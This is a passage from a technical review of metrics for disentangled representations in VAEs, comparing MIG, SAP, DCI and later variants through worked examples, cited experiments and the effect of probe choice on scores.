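Chen and colleagues claim three advantages for MIG over the older scores. First, it detects whether each factor lies along a single code dimension, which they call axis alignment. The beta-VAE score can miss misalignment because its classifier can combine dimensions. The FactorVAE score also detects misalignment, so this is an advantage only over the beta-VAE score.

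The second claim is that MIG needs no tuning. The beta-VAE score depends on L, the number of image pairs in each average. Chen and colleagues scored 20 ordinary VAEs at different values of L. As L rose, accuracy rose, the differences between models shrank, and the ranking of the models changed. The MIG estimator has no comparable setting. The number of random draws affects its precision, but not the quantity it estimates.

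That advantage depends on knowing the encoder's density and which images go with each factor value. Anyone who lacks either, or who wants to score mean codes, has to choose an estimator that has its own settings. Alafrange and colleagues, for example, estimate mutual information from each point's three nearest neighbours.

The third claim is that MIG suits any factorised latent distribution, meaning one in which the code dimensions are independent. Mutual information depends only on which code values occur with which factor values, and not on distances between them. Suppose a code dimension stores one of three categories under the labels 1, 2 and 3. The beta-VAE score would subtract these labels and the FactorVAE score would take their variance, but both operations are meaningless for categories. Relabelling the categories leaves the mutual information unchanged. A code "dimension" can even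 be a whole vector. In practice, MIG can be used only where the mutual information can be estimated accurately enough.

### The SAP score

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, take the encoder's mean as the code and build a matrix S of single-dimension predictions. For a continuous factor, they fit a straight line that predicts z_j from c_i, and S_ij is its R², which for such a line equals the squared correlation between the two. For a categorical factor, they choose one or more thresholds on c_i that separate the classes as well as possible. S_ij is then the balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy within each class, averaged over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The score is

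SAP = (1/K) Σ_j (S_aj − S_bj)

where a and b are now the two code dimensions that best predict z_j on their own.

The SAP score needs a special rule for unused dimensions. Kumar and colleagues set S_ij to 0 if the variance of c_i over the images is close to 0. Without this rule, a dimension that varied by only a thousandth of a unit, in proportion to an object's position, could have an R² of 1, because correlation ignores scale. It would then count as a perfect copy of the factor, although the noise that a VAE adds during training would be much larger than this variation.

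Small rotations lower SAP less than they lower DCI disentanglement. For two independent factors of equal variance and a code rotated by an angle θ, the entries of the SAP score matrix are cos²θ and sin²θ, so SAP is cos 2θ. At 10 degrees, SAP is 0.94, while DCI disentanglement with a linear probe is 0.39.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a low SAP score doesn't always mean poor disentanglement, since two dimensions may both follow the same factor and no other. They suggest grouping strongly correlated dimensions and computing the gap between groups.

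### The case for SAP on dSprites

The same paper introduced DIP-VAE, a VAE with an added penalty that makes the code dimensions uncorrelated. Version I applies the penalty to the encoder's means and pushes the variance of each mean towards 1. Version II applies it to the sampled codes, so this version can leave some dimensions unused. The table gives the dSprites results. The beta-VAE score is a percentage, and λ is the strength of the DIP-VAE penalty.

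| Model | Beta-VAE score | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| Beta-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ = 10 | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ = 5 | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ = 500 | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

The argument for SAP depends mainly on the third and fourth rows. DIP-VAE-I has the highest beta-VAE score, but its SAP score is about a third of the score for the beta-VAE with β = 60. Kumar and colleagues compared latent traversals from the two models and judged the beta-VAE better disentangled, even though all its images looked like hazy blobs. This judgement matches the models' order by SAP but not by beta-VAE score.

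They suggest that DIP-VAE-I does worse because it keeps every dimension active. The code has more dimensions than dSprites has factors, so the model may split one factor over several dimensions. Splitting lowers SAP but not the beta-VAE score, because every dimension that encodes a factor stays constant when the factor does. The disputed model in the MIG experiment also split orientation over two dimensions.

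The evidence is thin, however. The researchers who proposed SAP judged the traversals themselves, for a few models, and gave no numerical measure of how well SAP matched their judgement. Kim and Mnih's objections to comparing algorithms by traversals also apply here. The experiment does show that SAP can distinguish models with similar beta-VAE scores. Among the four models with beta-VAE scores above 95, SAP ranges from 0.19 to 0.55.

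Kumar and colleagues also scored the models on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "wearing hat". Their SAP values range from 0.35 to 3.93. Since SAP can't exceed 1, these are apparently percentages. If so, even in the highest-scoring model, the best code dimension for an attribute scored less than four percentage points above the second best on average.

### Both scores on one small code

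In this example, two independent binary factors, z_1 and z_2, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the code is c_1 = z_1 and c_2 = z_1 + z_2. The four combinations of factors are equally likely and give c_2 the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. The table shows the mutual information in bits and the accuracy of the best single threshold.

| | Bits about z_1 | Bits about z_2 | Accuracy for z_1 | Accuracy for z_2 |
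|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c_2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first dimension determines z_1 but gives no information about z_2, so the best guess of z_2 is right half the time. The second dimension, c_2, determines both factors when it is 0 or 2, which happens half the time. Otherwise each factor is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so c_2 has 0.5 bits of mutual information with each. Predicting that a factor is 0 when c_2 is 0 and 1 otherwise is right in three of the four combinations.

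Both factors have an entropy of 1 bit, so MIG is the average of the two gaps in bits, 0.5. SAP is the average of the two gaps in accuracy, 0.25. Neither score reflects that c_2 − c_1 recovers z_2 exactly, because each entry measures only one dimension.

Replacing c_2 with a clean copy of z_2 raises MIG to 1 but SAP only to 0.5. Treating the factors as numbers instead of categories, and filling the SAP matrix with R², gives the original code a SAP score of 0.5 and the clean code a score of 1. For binary factors, SAP can therefore double depending on whether they are treated as numbers or categories.

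### Why SAP can stop at 0.5

For a balanced binary factor, the clean code's accuracy gap can't exceed 0.5. A classifier given a useless code dimension can still guess the same class every time and be right half the time, so the second-best dimension scores at least 0.5, while the best scores at most 1. With m equally common classes, chance is 1/m and the maximum gap is 1 − 1/m.

Under the original definition, the same limit holds even for an unbalanced binary factor. A constant guess is always right for one class and always wrong for the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The exception is when only one dimension is active. Inactive dimensions score 0 instead of the chance level of 0.5, so the gap can reach 1. Adding a second dimension that contains only noise would then lower a perfect score from 1 to 0.5.

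Common implementations handle this exception differently. *metrics.py* fits a linear classifier to each dimension, records its raw accuracy and never sets unused dimensions to 0, so the limit of 0.5 applies throughout. Latte, a library of these metrics, sets low-variance dimensions to 0 for continuous factors but not for discrete ones. Locatello and colleagues train a linear classifier on 10,000 points and test it on 5,000 others. On separate test data, a useless dimension can score slightly below chance by luck, so the gap can slightly exceed 0.5. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by choosing the thresholds on the same test images they score.

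The limit matters most for datasets with many binary labels, such as CelebA. In dSprites, only shape is naturally categorical, and its three values limit its gap to 2/3. With R² as the score for the other four factors, a code that captures all five perfectly has a SAP of 0.93. Subtracting chance from every entry would not remove the limit, because it would lower both scores in the gap by the same amount. Dividing each categorical gap by 1 − 1/m would put all factors on a scale from 0 to 1.

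### What a straight line misses

If a code dimension and a factor are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − R²), so R² and mutual information rank the code dimensions identically for each factor. When the relation is nonlinear, the two measures can disagree completely, as they did for the dimension that separated a factor's outer values from its inner ones. The same happens when a factor depends on the square of a code dimension.

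Suppose dimension c takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the factor is z = c², which gives 4, 1, 1 and 4. Because c determines z, the normalised entry for MIG is 1. But z has the same value at c and −c, so the best-fitting straight line is flat and R² is 0. If no other dimension relates to z, the gap for this factor is 1 under MIG and 0 under SAP.

Treating z as a category changes the SAP entry again. One threshold can separate −2 from the other three values, which gives an accuracy of 0.75, while two can separate the outer values from the inner ones, which raises the accuracy to 1. Carbonneau and colleagues use a decision tree, which can place both thresholds, but the linear classifier in *metrics.py* can place only one.

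The zero for R² is wrong for someone who only wants to know where the information is, but it is a fair warning for someone who wants to use c to control an image generator. Carbonneau and colleagues note that a monotonic relation, one that only rises or only falls, lets a user steer the generator intuitively. With this c, a user who moved from −2 to 2 would see the factor fall and then rise again.

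R² can also be low when the relation is monotonic. Sepliarskaia and colleagues took two factors uniform between −1 and 1 and set c_1 = z_1¹⁵ and c_2 = z_2¹⁵. Each dimension determines its own factor exactly and is independent of the other factor. SAP was 0.32, which matches the formula for R². They argue that MIG gives such codes a score near 1, because an invertible change to a code dimension leaves its mutual information unchanged. This holds for exact mutual information, but an estimator with 20 equal-width bins would place about 86% of each dimension's values in the two middle bins and lose much of the detail.

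SAP can also be too high, because a linear fit can underestimate how strongly the second-highest-scoring dimension depends on a factor. In another example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, c_1 = z_1, c_2 = z_1²⁵ + z_2²⁵ and c_3 = z_2. They report a SAP of 0.98, although the R² formula gives about 0.90. Both values are high for a code in which one dimension depends on both factors.

The effect is larger for an angle encoded as its cosine and sine. The two dimensions are equally informative, and Carbonneau and colleagues found a MIG of 0.0. The SAP score was 0.6 because, for angles from 0 to 2π, the squared correlation with the angle is 0.61 for the sine and 0 for the cosine.

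## What each score rewards, and why they disagree

MIG and SAP gave different scores to the code that stores an angle as a cosine and a sine because they measure the relation between a factor and a code dimension differently. Scores can also disagree when they are computed from the same factor–code matrix, because they reward different patterns in it. Three codes for a pair of coin flips show this.

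### Three codes for two bits

Let z_1 and z_2 be independent fair bits. The aligned code stores each bit in its own dimension. The copied code stores z_1 twice, with c_1 = c_2 = z_1 and c_3 = z_2. The packed code puts both bits into one number, c_1 = 2z_1 + z_2, and fills c_2 with noise. All three codes contain both bits in full. The DCI scores below assume an ideal probe, which can fit any relation and divides importance equally between identical dimensions.

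| Code | D | C | MIG | SAP (with R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Packed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the copied code, each dimension encodes only one factor, so D is 1. The probe for z_1 assigns importance equally to two of the three dimensions, so C_1 = 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37. C_2 is 1, and the average of C_1 and C_2 is 0.68. For both MIG and SAP, the gap is 0 for z_1, because the copies tie, and 1 for z_2.

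In the packed code, c_1 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each combination of bits, so it determines both factors. The noise carries no information about either. Each factor has an entry of 1 for c_1 and 0 for the noise, so MIG and C are both 1. But c_1 matters equally for both factors, so D is 0.

SAP gives the packed code 0.5 because a straight line from c_1 accounts for 80% of the variance of z_1 and 20% of the variance of z_2, and SAP averages the two. The 0.5 is not a penalty for packing. If we treat the bits as categories and let the classifier use several thresholds, it recovers both bits perfectly. The packed and aligned codes then both score 0.5, the most that any code with two active dimensions can get for binary factors.

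Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, measured similar cases on 50,000 simulated points. When they spread one factor over two dimensions, D was 1.00, C was 0.68, MIG was 0.49 and SAP was 0.45. When they packed two factors into one dimension, C was 1.00, MIG was 0.82 and SAP was 0.88, the same SAP as for their aligned code.

In their packed case, D was 0.57 rather than 0, which they consider too high. But the formula gives about 0.58 when one dimension encodes two factors and another encodes a third factor alone, and several of their other scores also fit that layout. If they simulated that layout, partial credit was correct.

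### Completeness reported as disentanglement

MIG and SAP compare entries within a column of the matrix but never within a row, so they measure completeness. Locatello and colleagues concluded this in 2020, and *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) repeats it. Sepliarskaia and colleagues had already classified the scores the same way, and pointed out that any code with only one dimension satisfies completeness, however many factors it mixes. They report that only MIG, of five common scores, passes both of their theoretical tests, but they tested it against completeness.

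Researchers nevertheless often report MIG and SAP as measures of disentanglement. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) says that a higher score on either means better disentanglement because each factor then corresponds mainly to one dimension, but that property is completeness. Jain and colleagues (2026) still list the two scores beside DCI and the FactorVAE score as disentanglement metrics, without separating the properties.

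Packing does occur in trained models. In *FAVAE*, Yamada, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on the path of a point moving towards one of two goals. The path curved inward or outward, to one of five degrees, so these three factors gave only 20 possible paths. With a large β, a model could gather all three factors in a single dimension, which made its MIG large. Yamada and colleagues excluded such runs from their results, but the runs would have looked like successes on MIG alone.

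Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, report DCI disentanglement alongside MIG to catch this fault. The fault seems to be less of a danger on dSprites. They trained populations of VAEs, repeatedly replacing low-scoring models with variants of high-scoring ones, and used either MIG or D as the score. Over five runs with each score, selecting by MIG gave a higher MIG and about the same D as selecting by D. One likely reason is that a noisy dimension can hold 20 paths but not the 737,280 combinations in dSprites.

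### Agreement across thousands of models

Since MIG and D measure different properties, they might rank trained models differently. Locatello and colleagues tested how closely the scores agree, first on 12,000 models in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) and then on more than 14,000 in the 2020 study. The larger study used six kinds of VAE, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of eight datasets. The researchers compared scores by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

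Most of the scores correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, and mildly on the other datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were one of the two most closely correlated pairs. MIG correlated less closely with SAP, although MIG and SAP both measure completeness.

To explain this, Locatello and colleagues applied every reducing rule to the same matrix for each model. They did this with the importances from a probe made of boosted decision trees, then with the mutual information matrix and the matrix of single-dimension predictions. Whichever matrix they used, the rules from MIG, SAP and DCI completeness correlated strongly with one another. The rule for DCI disentanglement was consistently less correlated with those of MIG and SAP. So MIG and SAP agreed only weakly in the first comparison because they fill their matrices differently.

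The matrices can differ greatly. For one model trained on 3DShapes, object colour and size appeared more entangled when measured with boosted trees, while viewing angle and wall colour appeared more entangled when measured with mutual information. The SAP matrix also had many more intermediate values than the others. Locatello and colleagues attribute these to chance correlations and the difficulty of fitting a separate threshold for every pair of factor and dimension.

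The scores usually agree partly because of the types of code that VAEs learn. All the metrics give high scores to one-to-one codes and low scores to many-to-many codes, but they differ on codes that copy or pack factors. Locatello and colleagues found that their models learned one-to-one and many-to-many codes more often than codes that copy factors. A high correlation across such models is weak evidence that two scores measure the same thing, because few of the models learned codes on which the scores would differ.

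MIG and D can still disagree sharply on individual models. In one pair trained on 3DShapes, a FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94. Their latent traversals looked about equally disentangled, and Locatello and colleagues thought the DIP-VAE might be slightly better. They found this pair by searching for large disagreements, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

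The disagreement also matters when researchers use a score to choose training settings. Locatello and colleagues used a score to pick the best setting on one random seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen setting on another seed. The picked setting did at least as well in 81.9% of trials when judged by the same score, and in 62.1% when judged by a different score on the same dataset.

The scores agreed less in later comparisons. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of beta-VAE on each of two image datasets, one of cars and one of toys, and found that many pairs of scores correlated weakly or negatively. Julka and colleagues trained 45 VAEs on 3DShapes and found that MIG correlated negatively with every other score except their own measure of compactness. The correlations are less certain because both studies trained few models.

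The size of the code may also account for some of the contrast. Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten dimensions, whereas Carbonneau and colleagues varied the number from 2 to 64. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if a code represents every factor and has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, perfect modularity forces perfect compactness. A larger code can spread a factor over several dimensions without mixing it with others, so it can be modular without being compact.

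### The dispute over completeness

A low MIG is a fault only if completeness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, argue that completeness, which they call compactness, should not be part of the definition of disentanglement, though they accept that it makes a code easier to interpret. Their definition keeps the other two properties, modularity and explicitness. They arrived at nearly the same three properties as Eastwood and Williams, independently and at about the same time.

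Their first objection is that compactness can make a code less useful, and their example is the angle stored as a sine and a cosine. Their second is that forcing a network to find a minimal code may trap training in poor solutions, while allowing redundancy leaves many equally good ones to find. This objection is conjectural and concerns training more than scoring, since a score computed afterwards doesn't constrain training unless it also guides the choice of model.

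Carbonneau and colleagues extend the first objection from angles to composite factors. A light source, for example, has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity, so someone who wants to separate lighting from everything else in a picture has no reason to want it in a single dimension. The same is true of a speaker's identity in a recording, which includes pitch, speech rate and other qualities that even speech experts can't fully list. They think compactness is worth measuring only if one can first break the factors down into one-dimensional parts, which is often impossible with real data.

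*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) uses a definition of disentanglement based on transformations. When an object rotates, for instance, a separate part of the code should undergo a matching linear transformation. The factors in its test images were cyclic, and SAP, MIG and DCI scores were low. A continuous code needs at least two dimensions for each cyclic factor, so it can't satisfy SAP or MIG. Tonnaer gives the same explanation in a later thesis and notes that two other research groups had reached a similar conclusion.

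The low DCI disentanglement score needs a different explanation, because this score can stay near 1 when two dimensions share a cyclic factor. The paper suggests that boosted trees predict cyclic factors poorly and therefore give importance to irrelevant dimensions.

The case for completeness is stronger when the extra dimensions are plain copies of a factor. If two dimensions hold the same factor, someone who changes only one of them gives the decoder a contradictory code. But completeness scores can't distinguish this waste from a sensible use of two dimensions. In Carbonneau and colleagues' experiments, duplicated codes had the same MIG as sine-and-cosine codes and, when DCI used a random forest, the same completeness score of 0.7. To tell which kind of code produced a low score, one has to know the shape of the factor and look at the matrix.

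Completeness is therefore worth measuring separately for people who want to inspect or adjust single dimensions, but it isn't a general requirement. Modularity matters for more uses. Locatello and colleagues note that proposed uses in fairness, abstract reasoning and generalisation all rely on modularity, which DCI calls disentanglement. Modularity isn't enough by itself, though, because a code can be perfectly modular while ignoring most of the factors.

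For this reason Ridgeway and Mozer report explicitness beside modularity. Their modularity score starts from a row of the mutual information matrix. If z_a is the factor about which c_i carries most information, the dimension scores

1 − Σ_{j≠a} I(c_i; z_j)² / [(K − 1) I(c_i; z_a)²]

and the total is the plain average over dimensions. For explicitness, they test how well a simple linear classifier can recover each factor value from the whole code. On pictures of video game characters, raising β in a beta-VAE improved modularity but worsened explicitness. A single combined score would have hidden this trade-off.

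Their modularity score divides each row by its largest entry and weights every dimension equally, so tiny accidental entries in an unused dimension count as much as real ones. Carbonneau and colleagues found that such dimensions distort the score. This may be one reason the score was the outlier in the large agreement study, in which every code had more dimensions than there were factors.

### Repairs to MIG

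Several later scores also use mutual information but are designed to detect when one code dimension encodes several factors. MIG-sup, from *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020), computes a gap for each code dimension, where MIG computes one for each factor. It divides the dimension's mutual information with each factor by that factor's entropy, subtracts the second-largest result from the largest, and averages these gaps over dimensions. It is meant to accompany MIG, and only a one-to-one code scores 1 on both. Together they measure roughly what DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores do, without a trained probe.

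MIG-sup averages only over meaningful dimensions, but its definition doesn't specify how to identify them. Carbonneau and colleagues saw no objective way to set a threshold for this, so they counted every dimension. Then adding eight unused dimensions to a perfect two-dimensional code lowers its score from 1 to 0.2.

DCIMIG, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues introduced under the name 3CharM, also starts with the gap in each row but does not divide it by the entropy. It assigns each dimension to the factor it carries the most information about. Each factor then receives the largest gap among its dimensions, or 0 if it has none. The score is the sum of these gaps divided by the sum of the factors' entropies. Unlike MIG-sup, DCIMIG penalizes missing factors. A code that stores z_1 cleanly and ignores z_2 scores 0.5 on DCIMIG but 1 on D.

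DCIMIG rewards a code for having one good dimension per factor, whatever the other dimensions contain. It therefore gives copied codes a perfect score, as Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed. It also fails to penalize some packing. If the aligned code for two bits gains a third dimension that packs both, DCIMIG stays at 1, while MIG drops to 0 and D, computed from the mutual information matrix, drops to 0.5. Sepliarskaia and colleagues intended this, since their definition requires only that some subset of the dimensions be disentangled. DCIMIG suits someone who can find and use that subset, but not someone who needs the whole code to be disentangled.

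JEMMIG, from *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019), adds the joint entropy of a factor and its best dimension. If c_a and c_b are the dimensions with the most and second-most information about z_j, the score for that factor is

H(z_j, c_a) − I(z_j; c_a) + I(z_j; c_b)

and lower is better. The first two terms equal H(z_j | c_a) + H(c_a | z_j). JEMMIG therefore adds up three faults: what the best dimension misses about the factor, what it contains besides the factor, and what the runner-up also contains. The middle one detects packing. But because the faults are added together, the total doesn't identify them. The packed code scores 1 bit, and so does a code that copies both factors.

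The most recent of these repairs is the Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI), which Julka and colleagues proposed in 2024. It gives separate scores for modularity, compactness and explicitness. EDI uses a matrix in which each entry is the information one dimension carries about a factor, divided by the information the whole code carries about that factor. For a row or column, it takes the largest entry and subtracts the root mean square of the others. Explicitness is the information the whole code carries about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy.

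EDI compactness uses all the other entries, which corrects a limitation of the gap rule. MIG is 0 whether a code stores a factor in two identical dimensions or in four. In a code with eight dimensions, EDI compactness is 0.62 with two copies and 0.35 with four. Like DCI completeness, though, EDI compactness rises when a code gains unused dimensions. With two copies, it would be only 0.29 in a code with three dimensions.

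The table applies these scores to the three small codes. MIG-sup leaves out the noise dimension, and JEMMIG is in bits.

| Code | MIG | MIG-sup | DCIMIG | JEMMIG (lower is better) | EDI modularity | EDI compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Packed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Julka and colleagues argue that EDI is better calibrated than DCI, partly because it gave lower scores to their imperfect codes. In the packed case, EDI modularity was 0.43 and D was 0.57, and in the split case, EDI compactness was 0.57 and C was 0.68. These differences follow from the formulas, and there is no outside standard by which 0.43 is more accurate than 0.57. EDI and DCI agreed on which codes were perfect and which were faulty.

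## How probes, bins and sample sizes change the score

The codes for two coin flips have exact scores because we can calculate every entry of their factor–code matrices. For a trained encoder, we have to estimate the entries from a sample of images, using a probe or a set of bins. The choice of probe or bins can change a score more than the choice of model does.

### Raw pixels under three probes

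Eastwood and colleagues scored six representations with three kinds of probe. Their larger dataset, MPI3D-Real, consists of about a million photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. It has seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two rotations of the arm.

Two of the representations are artificial. The noisy labels are the true factor values plus a little random noise, and the mixed labels are sums of all the factors with nearly equal weights. The other four are the codes of a VAE and a beta-VAE, the output of a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and the raw pixel values.

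The first probe is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network. The second passes the code through sine waves of random frequencies, called random Fourier features (RFF), and fits a linear predictor to the results. The third is a random forest of 100 trees.

| Representation | Dimensions | D: MLP | D: RFF | D: forest | C: MLP | C: RFF | C: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
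| Noisy labels | 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Mixed labels | 7 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| VAE | 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Beta-VAE | 10 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet network | 512 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Raw pixels | thousands | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Raw pixels score more than twice as high as the beta-VAE on disentanglement with the forest probe, but less than half as high with the MLP probe. Chance can't explain this reversal, because each figure is an average over three random seeds with a standard deviation below 0.05. Informativeness doesn't explain it either, since it is at least 0.88 for every representation and probe.

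The choice of probe affects D much less for the short codes. For those with seven or ten dimensions, D varies by at most 0.07 between probes, compared with 0.20 for the ImageNet network and 0.62 for the pixels. On the second dataset, Cars3D, which has rendered cars with three factors, the forest again gives pixels their highest D, 0.53 against 0.39 with the MLP and 0.32 with RFF. The ImageNet network's D barely changes there, so D doesn't always depend strongly on the probe when the code is long.

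### Why a forest can favour pixels

Eastwood and colleagues don't explain the 0.84, but much of it probably comes from how a forest distributes importance. They use Gini importance, which measures how much each threshold test helps to separate the factor's values and assigns all of that importance to the one dimension tested. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a tree can test any one of them and leave the rest unused.

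Suppose a code has 1,000 dimensions, each equally related to two factors. A small random forest for each factor tests ten dimensions picked at random, so on average the two forests share 0.1 dimensions. Nearly every tested dimension has importance for a single factor, and the untested ones don't count toward the score, so the disentanglement score D is close to 1. A probe that spread its importance evenly over all 1,000 dimensions would give the same code a D of 0. Real forests run far more tests, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

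The completeness scores fit this explanation, since the forest used the pixels much more selectively than the MLP did. If the images have the usual 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, the MLP's C of 0.16 corresponds to importance spread evenly over about 2,700 pixel values, and the forest's C of 0.41 to about 260. Some of the high D may also reflect real disentanglement, since a corner pixel may show only the background.

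The MLP and RFF scores use a different importance measure from the forest, so the comparison changes both the probe and the measure. Under the same measure, the pixels' D still rises from 0.22 with the MLP to 0.37 with RFF, so changing the probe alone can change the score. It is unknown how much of the further rise to 0.84 with the forest comes from the importance measure. A paper that reports D should name the probe and the importance measure, and for long codes it should give D under at least two probes.

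### Explicitness and size

The probe's capacity also matters. In the same experiments, the noisy labels did well with weak probes, which can read them directly. Other representations overtook them as the probes became stronger, because no probe can remove the noise from the labels.

Eastwood and colleagues turn this dependence into a score of its own, explicitness (E). One trains probes of increasing capacity, from κ_1 to κ_T, and plots their test loss against capacity. For a forest, capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees. One then finds the area A between this curve and the code's own lowest loss, from the weakest probe to the one that reaches that lowest loss. For each factor,

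E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_T − κ_1)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)]

where ℓ_b is the loss from guessing and ℓ* is the best possible loss, usually 0. The overall score is the average over factors.

For example, suppose guessing has a loss of 1, and probes with capacities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have losses of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0. The area under the loss curve is 0.75 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 1.2. The denominator is 2, so E is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, E is 0. If it stays at 1 until the last probe and then drops to 0, the area is 3.5 and E is −0.75. A code that reaches its lowest loss with the weakest probe has an E of 1.

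A representation can have high explicitness (E) but low disentanglement (D). The mixed labels have a D of 0.13, but their E is 1.0 with the MLP because a linear function undoes the mixing. With the forest, their E is 0.72 because a tree needs many thresholds to approximate a sum.

E compares a code with its own lowest loss, so a code of pure noise, on which no probe can beat guessing, has an area of 0 and an E of 1. E therefore means little unless informativeness is reported with it. E also depends on how one measures capacity, and capacity is difficult to measure for neural networks. Switching between a logarithmic and a linear capacity scale left the ranking of representations essentially unchanged, except for raw pixels with the MLP.

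The other new measure, size, is S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions. Longer codes tend to be easier to use, but they have a lower S. For ordinary autoencoders on MPI3D-Real, increasing the code from 10 to 500 dimensions raised E from 0.72 to 0.93 and lowered S from 0.7 to 0.01.

To test whether E is useful, Eastwood and colleagues trained low-capacity probes on 14 further tasks, using 30 representations. With MLP probes, E had a correlation of 0.96 with performance, and D only 0.15. With forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80, and D had a slightly higher rank correlation than E. Each task was to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether a factor was above its median. These tasks are close to the predictions that E already measures, so some of the correlation comes from that similarity.

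### Importance for any probe, and what perfect scores prove

An MLP has no built-in importance scores, so Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE. It estimates how much a code dimension improves the probe's predictions, averaged over many choices of which other dimensions the probe is given. SAGE hides a dimension by replacing its values with random draws. It needs only the probe's outputs, so it can be used to compute D and C for any predictor.

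The choice of importance measure also affects what we can conclude from a perfect score. A code identifies the factors if it recovers them up to a harmless change such as reordering. Adding explicitness extends the earlier result about perfect D and C. The table assumes that L = K, the codes and factors have unit variance, the weakest probe is linear, and an importance is 0 exactly when the probe does not use that dimension.

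| Scores equal to 1 | What the code must be |
|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | The factors, up to order and sign |
| D, C and I | The factors, up to order and an invertible change to each one |
| I and E | An invertible linear mixture of the factors |

The first line amounts to recovery up to reordering and rescaling, because unit variance fixes the scale except for its sign. If the probe is linear, D, C and I are enough for this result. The last line describes the mixed labels.

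SAGE may not meet the condition on importances. A dimension can improve some predictions and worsen others by the same amount, so its average contribution is 0 even though the probe uses it. Eastwood and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute contributions instead, so that gains and losses can't cancel. Gini importances do meet the condition, but a forest is not an invertible function, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A D of 1 from SAGE or Gini importances would be strong evidence of a clean code, but not proof.

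### Lasso, forests and boosted trees

With lasso, the linear probe from 2018, D and C can be high even when the code is noise. Carbonneau and colleagues simulated eight factors and a code of eight random dimensions, with 20,000 samples. D and C should have been near 0, but with lasso both were above 0.3. The weights were tiny, but the formulas use only their proportions. Unpenalised weights that were pure sampling error would give a D of about 0.12, and the penalty raises D by setting some weights to 0. The informativeness score reveals the problem, because the probe's predictions are no better than guesses.

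Lasso can also miss duplication. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in two or four identical dimensions, C was 1.0 with lasso in both cases, but with a forest it was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. Lasso can put all its weight on one copy without increasing its loss, while the trees in a forest use different copies. For an angle stored as a cosine and a sine, lasso gave a D of 0.8 and a C of 1.0, while the forest gave a D of 1.0 and a C of 0.7. The lasso scores come from a probe that could barely use the cosine, as its informativeness of 0.6 shows.

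A stronger probe can give a worse score. Joshi and colleagues consider a code that copies every factor exactly, where one factor is the cube of another. A linear probe needs only the matching copy for each factor, so D is 1. Cubing preserves the order of the values, so a tree can use either of those two dimensions to predict either factor, and D falls below 1.

disentanglement_lib, the software that Locatello and colleagues released, uses neither of the 2018 probes. It fits gradient boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. It also treats every factor as a set of classes, so predicting the neighbouring orientation counts as a full error. A DCI score from this library is therefore not directly comparable with one from the 2018 paper.

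### Removing dimensions one at a time

Boosted trees can also hide duplication. Once one dimension predicts a factor almost perfectly, a second has little error left to correct. If c_1 = z_1 and c_2 is z_1 plus slight noise, the trees can give nearly all the importance to c_1. C will then be close to 1, although c_2 could replace c_1 with hardly any loss of accuracy.

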